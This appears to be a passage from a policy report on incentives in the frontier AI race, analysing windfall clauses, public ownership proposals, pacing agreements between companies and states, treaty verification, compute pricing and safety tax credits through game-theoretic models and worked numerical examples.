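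Deferring profits may be even harder to prevent. A company that spends its revenue on new data centres can show little profit for years while it becomes very powerful. O'Keefe and colleagues designed the schedule so that total payments never jump at a threshold, which removes any sharp reason to stop just below one. But once profits exceed 1% of world output, each extra dollar of expenses still saves the company 20 cents in donations. They suggest basing payments on the company's stock market value instead, because managers cannot easily push it down without angering shareholders. The company might then owe money in a year without profits, however.

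A company that earned a windfall would be one of the most powerful organisations in the world, and it might defeat a lawsuit or bribe the people who enforce the law. O'Keefe and colleagues propose that the company pay the recipients' legal fees and give them access to any AI that would help the company in court. This would help only while courts could still make the company obey. A government could also tax the windfall, since a private contract cannot override a tax. To avoid charging the company twice, O'Keefe and colleagues suggest that an independent body decide whether a given tax is good enough to replace the clause.

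### Buying influence

A promise of money may also make the public and its government less willing to restrain a company. O'Keefe and colleagues list this as a benefit of signing, since people who expect a share might press their government to leave the company alone. That pressure would be a problem if the government were trying to enforce a safety rule. To the worry that signatories would feel free to behave worse elsewhere, O'Keefe and colleagues reply that many good policies carry this risk.

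To stop companies from directing how the money is spent, *The Windfall Clause* suggests outside review, written reasons for decisions and a legal duty to act for the beneficiaries. It also suggests giving companies some say over the spending to win their support, which would weaken those protections.

### Profit caps and public funds

Neither O'Keefe and colleagues nor Bova and colleagues named a developer that had signed a windfall clause. The closest precedent in the 2020 report is OpenAI's 2019 profit cap, which limited the first investors' returns to one hundred times their investment. The cap depended on each investor's return rather than on world output. OpenAI dropped it when it restructured in 2025, which shows that a company can revise such a limit long before the limit matters.

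The main proposals of 2026 would use the state instead of a private contract. Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Suggests Electric Grid, Safety Net Spending in AI Era* (2026) reported that OpenAI suggested a public wealth fund in April. The fund would cover every citizen, including those with no money in financial markets, according to Noema's *OpenAI Proposes A ‘Social Contract’ For The Intelligence Age*. OpenAI's *Industrial policy for the Intelligence Age* (2026) calls the company's ideas "early and exploratory", which is much less than a binding commitment.

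In June, Senator Bernie Sanders introduced a bill for a one-time 50% tax on the stock of the largest AI companies. According to Roll Call (2026), the bill would apply to those with more than $200 million in annual sales and is unlikely to pass a Republican Congress. Sanders's office estimates that a yearly dividend of 5% would pay everyone in America more than $1,000 (*Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund*). A seven-member commission would vote the shares and could block decisions it considered harmful.

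President Trump has also considered public stakes in AI companies. In June, *Trump eyes public stake in $850bn OpenAI as Sanders wants 50%* (Stan, 2026) reported that he planned to discuss the idea with the companies, although no legal mechanism for it existed. By October, he had said only that he "might" do it (Stan, 2026, *Trump says the US might take a stake in OpenAI and Anthropic*).

In the race model, Sanders's tax resembles a compulsory pledge of half the prize. It would not need the companies' consent, so the participation constraint matters less. But it covers only companies in America, so a foreign rival would still keep everything it won. The effect on American companies would depend on how much their managers valued payments to the public.

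Public ownership would also change the government's incentives. The New Republic's *Bernie Sanders Unveils Plan for Public Ownership of AI* objects that it would tie taxpayers to the success of the AI companies. *Should Trump set up an AI sovereign wealth fund?* (Zuckerman, 2026) suggests that OpenAI and Anthropic may want a fund partly as insurance against regulation. By the Sanders office's figures, a safety rule that lowered the companies' value by 10% would cost each American about $100 a year in dividends. The commission could use its votes to demand more caution, but its members would know that voters were watching the size of the payment.

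## Agreements to slow development, between companies and between states

A windfall promise changes how much the winner keeps, but every company can still develop as fast as it likes. An agreement on pace limits that speed directly. Companies could make one among themselves, a government could impose a limit on its own industry, or several governments could sign a treaty. In each case, a participant may want everyone to go slowly and still gain by speeding up while the others hold back.

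At the World Economic Forum in January 2026, Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, said he thought he would support a pause in AI development if he knew that every competitor would pause too. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, agreed that this would be better for the world but said it was "very hard to have an enforceable agreement". The economists Fudenberg and Koh (2026) recount both statements in *Racing to Ruin*.

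### Three developers and a shared danger

Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, calculates how much faster competing developers would go than they would under a common rule limiting them all. The calculation covers a "takeoff period", which starts when AI can automate machine learning engineering and ends when AI surpasses human scientists in every field. In the model, each developer chooses a fixed share of its computing power to spend on making its models more capable. Another 5% goes to safety research, and the rest serves customers.

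A powerful model adds some danger every month it is in use. Training a stronger one adds more, because nobody yet knows how it will behave. Safety knowledge reduces both dangers. A slower developer has more of this knowledge by the time it reaches each level of capability, but it also spends more months exposed to these dangers. In Gan's main scenario, the extra knowledge lowers the risk more than the extra months raise it, so delay makes a catastrophe less likely.

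A catastrophe at any one developer destroys the value of every developer. If no catastrophe occurs, each developer keeps its ordinary business and one also wins a commercial prize. Arriving first makes a developer more likely to win the prize but doesn't guarantee it. A developer that is a year ahead of two equally matched rivals wins 55% of the time, compared with a third of the time if all three are level.

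Let V be the amount of danger that one more month of delay removes if all N developers delay together. A developer that delays alone removes only V/N. The delay costs it ρ, the monthly rate at which it discounts future profits, and it also costs some chance of winning the prize. If κ measures how strongly a head start improves the odds and π is the prize's share of the industry's total value, that second cost is κ(N − 1)π/N. The developer accepts the delay if

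V/N ≥ ρ + κ(N − 1)π/N, which simplifies to V ≥ Nρ + κ(N − 1)π.

When a common rule makes everyone wait the month, the danger falls by the full V and nobody's odds change, so waiting is worthwhile if V ≥ ρ.

Gan uses three developers, a ρ of 0.25% a month, a κ of 7.5% and a π of one half. A racing developer then accepts a month of delay only if V is at least 8.3%, which is 33 times the threshold under a common rule. The results are as follows:

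| Situation | Compute spent on capability research | Length of takeoff period | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three developers race | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| They compete, but speed does not affect who wins the prize | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
| Common rule | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |
| Common rule that may delay arrival by 12 months at most | 7.7% | 30 months | 47% |

Research could continue even at a research share of 0.06%. Compute doubles every six months in this scenario, so after 69 months each developer has nearly 3,000 times as much as it started with, and 0.06% of that is more than its entire original stock. The last row may be more useful to a government that could never get agreement on a four-year delay, since a one-year delay removes 28 of the 75 percentage points.

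### Why the developers race

The developers go above the common rule's threshold for two reasons. They are competing for the prize, and each counts only a third of the danger that its own speed adds, which Gan calls the hazard externality.

How much of the added risk comes from the contest, and how much from developers ignoring some of the danger they create, depends on which Gan removes first. Removing the contest first lowers the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 12%, which is 91% of the way to the level under the common rule. If Gan first makes each developer count all the danger it creates, the chance falls to 33%, and the contest explains only the remaining 39% of the gap. The contest's average share is 65%. The order matters because the two forces multiply each other. A developer that ignores two thirds of the danger gives three times as much weight, relative to the danger, to everything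 it gains from speed, including the prize.

The contest matters less when the danger is smaller. If the chance of catastrophe at full speed is 25% instead of 75%, the contest accounts for 69% of the gap when Gan removes it first and 20% when he removes it second, for an average of 44%.

### Slowing down alone

If one of the three developers adopts the slow pace of the common rule by itself, its rivals reduce their research from 50% to 35% of compute, and the chance of catastrophe falls from 75% to 57%. This is 27% of the improvement that the same limit would bring if it bound all three, because the other two are still racing each other and either can cause the catastrophe.

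Smaller acts of restraint may have no effect on rivals. In Gan's model, if one developer slows down slightly, its rivals also slow down when the prize is large compared with the business each developer keeps regardless of who wins. They speed up when the prize is comparatively small. The main scenario lies exactly on the boundary between these cases, so rivals do not respond.

Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, whose model of a race to AGI came up earlier, are more hopeful about restraint. According to their university's account of the paper (UChicago Harris, 2026), competitors should slow down if one company can convincingly commit to moving more cautiously, and all of them may end up better off. The two papers do not conflict much, since rivals in Gan's paper also slow down when one developer makes a drastic cut. Gan also quantifies the effect, and finds it disappointingly small for a single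 company.

They also suggest a self-interested reason for a company to restrain itself, or to ask the government to restrain everyone. Common limits relieve each company of the pressure to keep up with the others, so a chief executive who calls for regulation while spending billions on development may sincerely want it because it would benefit the company.

A common rule would have to limit something officials can see, and compute is the obvious candidate. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find that such limits can backfire. Giving each firm more resources always brings AGI sooner, but it can also make AGI safer, because firms spend part of the extra resources on safety. This happens when there are few enough firms that reaching AGI has a positive expected value for them. With more firms than that, the effect on safety reverses. A cap on compute might therefore raise the risk per attempt in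 an industry with two firms and lower it in one with ten.

### Publishing everything

In Gan's model, developers would also slow down if each immediately published every capability finding. No developer could get ahead, so there would be no contest. Each developer's research would advance the whole industry, and the danger it added and the time it saved would affect everyone in the same proportion. Each developer would then weigh danger against delay as a common rule does, and together they would choose the same slow pace as under that rule.

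This is consistent with the earlier race models, in which public information about capabilities could make a close race more dangerous. In those models, a team learns how far its rival has got, as it would from published test scores, but does not receive the rival's discoveries, so there is still something to win. Publishing the methods removes the lead.

Gan describes this as an ideal, and companies would not reach it because a developer that publishes six months late gets a six-month head start. Any research it keeps private restores a reason to hurry. Published findings would also reach foreign rivals, which the model leaves out, and presumably criminals.

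### Where the numbers come from

Gan assumed values for the danger and the contest rather than measuring them at real companies. The 18 months, the 75% and the number of developers come from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. So does a fourth input, a 40% chance of catastrophe if outside assessors estimate each company's risk and the government caps it. Gan calls these illustrative judgments. He also assumed that racing developers spend half their compute on capability research and then chose the value of κ that produces that share.

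This last step builds much of the contest's importance into the model. At a research share of 50%, V is 8.3% a month, while discounting and the shared danger can justify a threshold of only 0.75%. In the model, only the contest can account for the rest. Real developers might race for another reason, such as managers thinking the danger is small, and the method would still attribute their haste to the prize.

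The calibration fails for some inputs. If the takeoff period would take less than about 13 months at full speed, no value of κ leads developers to choose a 50% share. If κ keeps its original value, developers in a takeoff period of 9 or 12 months spend 95% on research, the most the model allows. The calibration also fails if the chance of catastrophe at full speed is below about 11.8%, because discounting and the shared danger alone then push developers beyond 50%. Gan notes that surveys of AI researchers report median estimates of 5% to 10%. Those estimates do not assume a takeoff at full speed, while Gan's do, so the two are not directly comparable. But if the survey medians were right even for a fast takeoff, Gan's split between the two forces would not be reliable.

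The common rule's advantage is more robust than the explanation for it. In every case that Gan reports, racing carries a much higher chance of catastrophe than coordination. This result depends, however, on safety researchers learning something useful during the extra months. If they learned nothing, a slower pace would only prolong exposure to the risk, and no developer or rule-maker in the model would choose it.

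### When companies can restrain each other

In Gan's model, developers choose their pace only once, so none can respond when a rival breaks a pledge to go slowly, and voluntary pledges always fail. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), two firms can watch each other and change speed at any time, which allows pledges to hold under some conditions.

In their model, the level of AI capability that safety research can handle rises at a steady speed v, where 1 is the fastest that a firm can develop its AI. There is no danger as long as the more advanced firm stays at or below that level. A firm's profit grows at rate α with its own capability and shrinks at rate β with its rival's. The firms can race at full speed or pace, which means advancing only at speed v.

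Take the simplest case, where going beyond the safe level creates a constant rate of danger, λ. If both firms race instead of pacing, their profits grow faster by (1 − v)(α − β). Both therefore prefer pacing if

λ ≥ (1 − v)(α − β).

But if the rival is going to race whatever happens, a firm that slows down gives up growth of (1 − v)α. It races too if

λ ≤ (1 − v)α.

The second threshold is higher than the first, so there is a range in which both statements are true. For α = 2, β = 1 and v = 0.5, this range runs from 0.5 to 1. Below 0.5, the firms race. Above 1, racing forever is no longer an equilibrium, because even a firm with a reckless rival does better by slowing down for a while. Between 0.5 and 1, the firms pace or race depending on which they expect from each other.

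In that middle range, an agreement works without a fine if it convinces each firm that the other will keep to it. Expectations matter a lot because the temptation to race may be small. In one of Fudenberg and Koh's examples, a firm with a slight lead over a rival that never slows down earns only about 1.5% less by slowing down than by racing.

Faster safety research lowers both thresholds, because firms that match its pace give up less growth. Funding safety research could therefore make an agreement easier to keep, as well as making AI safer directly.

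All this assumes each firm can see what the other is doing. Companies use new models internally for some time before releasing them, so a firm could speed up in secret and build a lead before its rival noticed. Above the upper threshold, pacing can survive any delay before discovery. Below the lower threshold it never survives, and in the middle range it may survive only if the delay is short enough. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that companies could gain by letting an outside evaluator track their internal research, since this would reveal early that a firm was secretly speeding up.

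Better information can sometimes make matters worse, though. In *Racing to Ruin*, Fudenberg and Koh study firms that can stop for good but cannot restart. Each suspects that its rival may be a type that never stops. If trust is low, both race until disaster strikes. If trust is moderate, they may stop at once or never. Faster detection can make stopping less likely when trust is moderate, because a firm then loses little by waiting for its rival to stop, and a firm that expects its rival to wait has less reason to stop first. Stopping immediately becomes an equilibrium again only when detection is faster still.

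These two models include only two firms, and both firms know how dangerous each step is. Real developers disagree widely about the danger. A developer that estimates λ to be below the lower threshold would expect to gain from a race that its rival wants to avoid, even if the two trusted each other completely.

### Pacing the frontier and the White House Accord

In July 2026, employees of AI companies published an open letter asking for government support for pacing AI development. In September, Dario Amodei published an essay calling on developers to slow down so that safety research and institutions could catch up. He proposed placing outside evaluators inside the companies, coordinating the pace across the industry, and cooperating with other countries, according to the news agency ANI (*Sam Altman, Elon Musk endorse Dario Amodei's suggestion to slow pace of AI development*, September 2026).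 Anthropic committed to accepting outside evaluators without waiting for other companies, and OpenAI's Sam Altman promised to match that commitment.

The evaluators are the part a company can adopt alone. They correspond to the shorter delay before discovery in Fudenberg and Koh's model. They would make a later agreement on pace easier to keep, but they don't by themselves limit how fast anyone develops AI.

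On September 29, President Trump and the heads of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. According to Gan's summary, each company will monitor what its models can do and whether they behave as intended, in areas such as cybersecurity and biological and chemical threats. An internal team will check that these controls work, an outside auditor will examine them, and an independent committee of the board will oversee the results. The companies will also meet regularly to set safety standards.

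The accord is voluntary, sets no penalties, and does not address how fast companies may develop AI. According to its text, it "may make sense to codify these steps" in law at some point. In November, Gan still described the accord as the industry's latest response to the calls for restraint.

In Gan's model, the accord therefore does not slow the race. The audits could help somewhat by leading companies to put more effort into safety. If every developer raised its safety share from 5% of compute to 25%, the chance of catastrophe would fall from 75% to 54%. But the developers would respond to the lower danger by racing harder, putting all their remaining compute into capability research. Under a common rule, the same safety share would bring the chance down to 4%. Turning the accord into law would make the audits compulsory but still leave each company free to choose its speed.

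The model cannot be used to evaluate the audits themselves. The audits might catch a dangerous AI system that a company would otherwise have released, a benefit in addition to any change in safety spending. The accord does not require companies to publish the results, so outsiders may find it hard to tell whether the audits catch such systems.

### The antitrust obstacle

Companies that wanted to go further and agree on a pace of development would have to consider competition law. An agreement among rivals to delay better products could look very much like an agreement to restrict output. A law firm that Gan cites says the accord's regular meetings may already raise antitrust concerns, even though they are only about safety.

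American antitrust law leaves some room for such agreements. Department of Justice guidance applies a "rule of reason" to qualifying research ventures and standard-setting, weighing their benefits against the harm to competition instead of condemning them outright. Gan suggests treating safety standards and limits on research differently from agreements on prices or output, though he does not claim that an exemption would be harmless. In his model, customers under a common rule would get more of each developer's compute but wait longer for better AI models. The model has no prices, so it cannot show whether they would gain or lose overall.

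The common rule in Gan's calculations is the pace that maximises the developers' combined value, which is what a cartel would choose. It leaves out customers, who might want faster progress, and everyone else a catastrophe would hurt, who might want slower progress. According to Fudenberg and Koh, some critics of the pacing proposals have warned that government intervention could mainly protect established companies and their profits. If a legislature set the pace, competitors would not need to make an agreement, and the legislature could consider the interests that a cartel ignores, but it could not bind companies in other countries.

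### Two conditions for a treaty

No one can reliably fine a government the way a government can fine its own companies. A treaty to slow AI development therefore has to meet both conditions from the earlier example of the fine, applied to states instead of developers.

Let B be what a state gains by joining and complying, compared with staying outside. This includes the benefit of the other members' restraint and the cost of its own. Breaking the rules in secret would bring it an additional gain, g. Inspectors catch a state that cheats with probability q, but they also wrongly accuse an honest one with probability r. An accused state suffers a penalty F, which could be a fine or a loss of trade. Its payoffs are

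- B − rF if it joins and complies,
- B + g − qF if it joins and cheats,
- 0 if it stays outside.

Complying is at least as good as cheating if B − rF ≥ B + g − qF, which simplifies to

(q − r)F ≥ g,

and at least as good as staying outside if

B − rF ≥ 0.

If g is 10, q is 0.5 and r is 0.1, the penalty has to be at least 10/0.4 = 25. An honest state then expects to lose 0.1 × 25 = 2.5 to false accusations, so membership has to be worth at least 2.5. The next table keeps g at 10 and varies the quality of the inspections.

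| Chance of catching a cheat (q) | Chance of accusing an honest state (r) | Smallest penalty that deters cheating | Benefit needed for honest states to join |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.1 | 12.5 | 1.25 |
| 0.5 | 0.1 | 25 | 2.5 |
| 0.5 | 0.3 | 50 | 15 |
| 0.2 | 0.1 | 100 | 10 |

A penalty deters cheating only to the extent that guilty states are more likely to suffer it than innocent ones. If q and r are equal, no penalty deters cheating. False alarms raise the penalty a treaty needs and also make an honest state more likely to suffer it. Negotiators cannot make up for poor inspections with ever larger penalties, because a large enough penalty keeps honest states away. If B is 5 and r is 0.1, any penalty above 50 does this.

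Nearly every country pledged to cut emissions under the Paris Agreement on climate change, and Gan's companion paper on treaties, *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026), cites this as a sign that rivals can agree. In the terms used here, the agreement's F is close to zero, so the joining condition is easy to meet, but nothing in the agreement enforces the other condition.

B also depends on who else joins, because a state gains little from a pact that leaves out most advanced development. If B would be 5 with every relevant developer covered and rises in proportion to coverage, then with a penalty of 25 no state should join until the pact covers at least half of development. Every state might wait for the others, even though all of them would join a pact that already had full coverage.

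### Certifying countries

*International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager et al., 2023) proposes a new international organisation that would set standards for how states oversee AI and certify the states that meet them. Each government would license and inspect its own companies. International aviation already works somewhat like this, with a UN agency that audits how well governments supervise their airlines.

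Members would enforce the certificate through trade restrictions. They would ban imports from uncertified countries if the goods were made with the help of AI. They could also refuse to export specialised chips and other AI inputs to those countries. A country might have to apply both bans to earn a certificate, so each new member would increase the economic pressure on countries still outside.

If exclusion from trade costs a state T, staying outside is worth −T instead of 0, and the joining condition becomes

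B − rF ≥ −T.

A state with a B of 1 would refuse the treaty in the example, because it would expect to lose 2.5 to false accusations, leaving it at −1.5. If it would lose 2 by staying out, it would join, but it would still be worse off than if the treaty had never existed, which is a poor basis for willing cooperation.

Small trading countries would feel this pressure most. The United States and China, whose participation matters most to the pace of frontier AI, could most easily withstand it. Members would also hurt themselves by refusing to trade with them, so the threat might not be credible. As more goods involve some AI in their design or production, customs officers would have to either ban almost everything or rely on the exporter's paperwork. And since the proposal covers only civilian AI, a government could supervise its companies strictly while racing to develop AI in a military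 laboratory.

### Sharing chips and benefits

Members could instead raise B by giving something valuable only to those who join. In *Chips for Peace* (2024), Cullen O'Keefe proposed that the United States and its allies regulate their own frontier AI, share the benefits of safe systems widely, and keep advanced chips from states that would undercut them. In the example above, a share of chips or income worth 2 would bring in the reluctant state just as a trade loss of 2 would, but would leave it better off than before.

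Members can also punish cheating by withdrawing a benefit. If a state caught cheating lost chips worth 2, the other penalties would only have to total 23. *A Pigouvian Matchmaker Mechanism for De-escalating the AGI Race* (2026) applies a similar idea to companies. An intermediary arranges for laboratories to share compute and data, and charges them a fee equal to the extra risk created by their faster progress. A laboratory that cheats loses access to future deals. In the model, joining is the best choice as long as direct deals between laboratories are costly to arrange and the gain from sharing greatly exceeds the fee.

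The fee is there because sharing makes everyone faster, which is also the main drawback of rewarding restraint with chips or data. A state that received advanced chips for joining would also have more to gain from secretly breaking the rules. In the example, if the chips raised g from 10 to 15, the penalty would have to rise from 25 to 37.5. Medicines, cheap access to finished AI systems or a share of tax revenue would avoid this problem, since none of them helps a state build a more capable model.

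### Verification and time to respond

Arms control offers some experience with inspections. Under the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles, the Soviet Union and the United States destroyed 2,692 missiles while inspectors from each side watched the other. Missiles are large objects that inspectors can count, but a data centre that trains a new model may look much like one that answers customers' questions, and it can switch between the two without moving any chips. A limit as low as the one in Gan's main scenario would be especially hard to check, because a developer that secretly spent 1% of its compute on capability research would use more than fifteen times the limit.

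Inspectors also have to detect cheating quickly. In *Agreements Have a Clock*, restraint lasts only while each country still has time to respond to a secret advance by the other. Between equally capable countries, an agreement holds only if a country that cheats would need a long enough lead before its advantage became decisive. If a short lead is enough, the other country finds out too late, and the size of the penalty F doesn't matter because no one can impose it.

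Gan applies this test to a plan by the AI Futures Project in which the United States and China agree in 2029 not to race, pause in 2035 when AI matches the best human experts, and restart in 2040. A pause this long can grow weaker over time because companies may keep buying chips to serve their customers, which would give a country that later broke the agreement far more compute to use. Under the formula in Gan's model of companies, development that would take 18 months without a pause would take about 11 months after a one-year pause and about one month after a five-year pause. This assumes that compute keeps doubling every six months and that the cheater puts half of it into research.

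The leading country also has to worry that its restraint can shorten the time a follower needs to catch up, even if it keeps its lead throughout. A treaty could slow all of this down by limiting the number of chips as well as their use, and chips are easier to count than research projects. But every state would then lose the ordinary services that the missing chips could have provided, which lowers B and makes the treaty harder to join.

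## Subsidies, compute prices and rewards for safe conduct

A government can also pay developers for safety, much as treaty members might offer chips to states that join. In the earlier example, a fine of $6 million was enough to make a developer test its model. A $6 million payment for testing would work equally well and leave the developer with $46 million instead of $40 million, so no company would move abroad to escape it. But taxpayers would have to fund the payment, and officials would still have to check that the developer ran the test.

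In Tsoy's model of a supply chain, subsidies, unlike fines, raise profits as well as safety investment. Their effect on safety depends on which company receives them. If the travel agencies do some safety training of their own, paying the provider to do more doesn't make the chatbot safer, because the agencies cut back by the same amount. A subsidy to the provider improves safety only when the agencies have stopped training altogether.

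### The price of compute

Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager (2023), in *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI*, study what happens when a government changes the price of compute. Each developer in their model buys compute and splits it between performance and safety. Its chance of winning the race is its share of the total performance, so a developer with twice the performance of its only rival has a two-thirds chance of winning. The winner receives a prize of 1. If a disaster occurs, no developer receives the prize and each loses d. In the main version of the model, any developer can cause a disaster, whether or not it wins.

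If a developer spends X₁ on performance and X₂ on safety, then

performance = B·X₁^β,

safety = A·X₂^α / performance^θ.

Safety here means the odds of not causing a disaster, so a value of 9 corresponds to a 90% chance of avoiding one. A and B measure how productive the developer is, and α and β measure how fast its results improve with more compute. The key parameter, θ, measures how much harder it gets to make a system safe as the system becomes more capable.

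Multiplying both kinds of spending by c multiplies safety by c^(α − θβ), so extra compute all round makes a system safer only if α is greater than θβ. Jensen and colleagues find that dearer compute lowers the risk of disaster in the opposite case, when

θ > α/β.

As a worked case, take two identical developers with α and β both at 0.5, so that four times the compute doubles performance. A disaster costs each of them 0.5, and each starts with a 90% chance of not causing one, which makes the combined risk 19%. Solving the equations for a price cut of three quarters gives these results:

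| θ | Risk at the original price | Risk at a quarter of the price | Share of compute spent on safety, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 19% | 12% | 29%, then 20% |
| 1 | 19% | 19% | 40%, then 40% |
| 2 | 19% | 21% | 67%, then 79% |

In the last row, the developers move more of their compute to safety, but their systems become more capable so quickly that the risk still rises. By the same figures, quadrupling the price would lower the risk by only about two percentage points. A government would also need to know θ to choose between a tax and a subsidy, and nobody has a good estimate. Jensen and colleagues mention an experiment in which helpful and harmless language models improved at similar rates as they grew, but that is thin evidence about systems that could cause a disaster.

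### Subsidising one developer

Instead of changing the price for everyone, a government could give one developer a discount. With θ at 2 in the worked case, halving one developer's price raises the risk from 19.0% to 19.4%. A 99% discount lowers the risk to about 17%, and the risk approaches zero as the price does. Jensen and colleagues explain that a large enough subsidy leaves rivals practically unable to compete, so the favoured developer can focus on safety. This result depends on the prize being fixed. A developer that wanted a more capable system for its own sake would keep spending on performance even without a serious rival.

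When one developer is better at producing performance and any developer can cause a disaster, the safer recipient of a moderate subsidy depends on θ. When θ is low, subsidizing the weaker developer is safer, because a wider gap would lead it to cut corners. When θ is high, subsidizing the stronger one is safer, because a bigger lead eases the competitive pressure on it. At the highest values of θ in the paper's example, giving no subsidy is safer still.

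Subsidising the more safety-conscious developer can backfire. It works if only the winner can cause a disaster and the rival thinks safety is trivially easy. If the two disagree less about how hard safety is, or if either can cause a disaster, subsidising the rival may do more good. When the cautious developer differs only in considering a disaster worse, Jensen and colleagues find that it is often better to subsidise the other one, because a reckless developer that falls behind will sacrifice much more safety to catch up than a cautious one will. If developers knew that a government followed this advice, they would have a reason to seem reckless.

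Jensen and colleagues got these findings by solving the model at many chosen parameter values, and do not claim to have proved them. The model also assumes that developers know each other's costs and beliefs and cannot leave the race.

### Rewards and sanctions between rivals

*Mediating artificial intelligence developments through negative and positive incentives* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2021) compares rewards with punishments in the evolutionary race described earlier, where teams copy whoever is doing well. The teams reward and punish each other. A safe team can slow down an unsafe rival, for example by reporting it to the authorities, or speed up another safe team by sharing staff and knowledge. Either action also slows down the team that takes it.

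A safe team moves at speed 1 and an unsafe one at speed s. Let a be the speed that a team gives up and g the speed that its rival loses or gains. In a long race for a large prize, a team that punishes does better than an unsafe team, against a mixture of the two types, if the risk of a setback exceeds

1 − 1/(3s − 2a),

assuming that the sanction costs as much speed as it takes away and is no larger than s. For a team that rewards, the threshold is

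1 − (1 + g − a)/(3s).

In the earlier example with a speed of 1.5, teams needed outside rules when the risk was between 33% and 78%. The formulas show how much of that range each incentive covers:

| Incentive | Speed given up (a) | Effect on the rival's speed (g) | Risk above which safety has the advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | 78% |
| Sanction | 0.75 | 0.75 | 67% |
| Sanction | 1.5 | 1.5 | 33% |
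| Reward | 0.75 | 0.75 | 78% |
| Reward | 1.5 | 3 | 44% |

A sanction can work even if it hurts both teams equally, and the one in the third row stops both. A reward has to help the recipient more than it hurts the giver. Teams that give rewards also stay rare, because safe teams that accept rewards without giving any do better. Han and colleagues find that sanctions usually reduce unsafe work at least as much as rewards, except when rewards hurt the giver a lot but are very effective, as in the last row.

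Sanctions can also slow harmless innovation. When the risk is below 33%, every team does better by working fast, but a sanction that slows its target much more than the team imposing it can still eliminate fast work. If a team gives up 0.1 of its speed to reduce its unsafe rival's speed by 1, it moves at 0.9 while the rival moves at 0.5, so the slower method wins. Rewards did not have this effect in the simulations. Han and colleagues therefore suggest rewards when the risk is unknown and sanctions when it is clearly high. As in their earlier work, they leave out harm to people outside the race. A government subsidy would differ from these rewards because taxpayers would fund it and it would not have to take the form of extra speed.

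### Catalytic regulation

The law professor Yonathan Arbel makes a political case for rewards. Arbel (2026), in *Catalytic Regulation*, proposes a set of them:

- a tax credit for developers' safety research;
- a tax credit for customers who use AI systems with a safety certificate, perhaps 10% of what they pay per token (the unit of text by which providers charge);
- an "AI Safety Charter" that would give safer companies priority in government purchasing, faster security clearances and access to government data;
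- a presidential medal and a public ranking for safety research.

The first proposal follows the Orphan Drug Act of 1983, which offered companies tax credits for research on rare diseases. Hundreds of drugs for these diseases won approval in the following decades. The customer credit follows the tax breaks for energy-efficient appliances, which led foreign manufacturers to redesign their products for American buyers. It could likewise influence foreign AI developers that American law cannot easily bind.

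Arbel argues that these measures are politically easier than mandates because they impose no compliance costs and do not ask senators to restrict American companies in a race with China. *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, describes a federal government worried about overregulation and opposed to state laws on frontier AI. Funding research now could also teach regulators what to require later. Volvo fitted three-point seat belts in 1959, nine years before federal law required seat belts in new American cars.

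The fuller academic version may be harder to pass because it also penalises unsafe developers. *Racing to Safety*, by Eyal-Cohen and Arbel, would take back their tax benefits and spend the money on public safety programmes. Narotzki, reviewing an earlier draft, describes tax surcharges on companies that deploy systems with preventable risks. He expects companies to lobby against the penalties, and some could move abroad to avoid them, which rewards were meant to prevent.

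Americans for Responsible Innovation's *AI Security Tax Incentive* (2025), a memo from an advocacy group, proposed a 25% tax credit for research on AI security and responsible development, to expire after ten years. Axios' *Tech advocates push AI tax incentive in reconciliation* (2025) reported that the group would press Republicans to add the credit to that year's budget package. The package became law in July and let companies deduct domestic research costs immediately, according to *Research and development tax rules for AI companies*, an unsigned legal guide. This deduction lowers the cost of capability research as well as security research.

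As of September 2025, no bill tying tax incentives to AI security audits had moved beyond the proposal stage in the U.S. or UK, according to the RAND Forecasting Initiative's *Before 1 January 2029, will either the U.S. or UK enact a* (2025). OpenAI has proposed a federal framework with a "procurement gate", but the Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) points out that the framework does not spell out the gate's prerequisites.

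### Paying for work that would happen anyway

A credit wastes public money if developers would have done the research without it. To prevent this, Americans for Responsible Innovation would require a developer to spend more on qualifying research than it did the year before. This requirement is easy to meet in an industry whose budgets grow every year.

It also matters which dollars earn the credit. Haykel, in *AI Security Tax Incentives*, explains the group's proposal with a fictional developer that spends $40 million and receives 25% of the whole amount, or $10 million. If it had spent $39 million the year before, the government would be giving $10 million for $1 million of new research. A credit on the increase alone would cost $250,000. (Haykel then treats the $10 million as income exempt from tax, which at the 21% federal rate would save the company only $2.1 million. An ordinary tax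 credit would save it the full amount.)

The requirement could even reward erratic spending. A developer that spent $40 million every year would get nothing, while one that alternated between $20 million and $60 million could claim $15 million every second year. Comparing each year's spending with the average of several earlier years would reduce this problem.

Arbel replies that large developers have enough money for safety research but choose to spend it elsewhere. OpenAI promised its safety team 20% of the compute it had secured, and by his account gave it 1% or 2%. A credit could sway a research director deciding where to assign the next engineers or chips. This is a good argument for rewarding increases in safety spending, since a credit on last year's spending would not affect that decision.

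### Relabelling capability research

Scores on many safety benchmarks correlate with general capability, so a developer could honestly report better safety scores just by building a stronger model. The 2025 proposal also covers eight broad areas, including "human-AI collaboration", in which much ordinary product research might qualify.

Arbel calls this the most serious objection to a research credit. He proposes audits, and argues that developers already have every reason to invest in capabilities, so scheming for a modest subsidy at the risk of their reputations would be irrational. But a company can benefit by reclassifying work it was already doing, which takes little more than paperwork. Narotzki notes that tax authorities may lack the expertise to judge such claims, and reports that Eyal-Cohen and Arbel would start with broad categories of spending that officials can verify, then refine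 them over time. Americans for Responsible Innovation would require developers to publish the research for which they claim the credit, which would at least let other scientists judge it.

The equations of Jensen and colleagues give an idea of what is at stake. The next table applies a 25% credit to the two developers in the worked case, first to safety compute only and then to all compute, as if they had relabelled everything:

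| θ | Risk with no credit | Credit on safety compute only | Credit on all compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 19.0% | 17.3% | 17.3% |
| 1 | 19.0% | 17.7% | 19.0% |
| 2 | 19.0% | 18.5% | 19.4% |

An honest credit reduces risk slightly in every row. Complete relabelling makes no difference when capability does not make safety harder, but when θ is 2, it turns the credit's small reduction in risk into a small increase.

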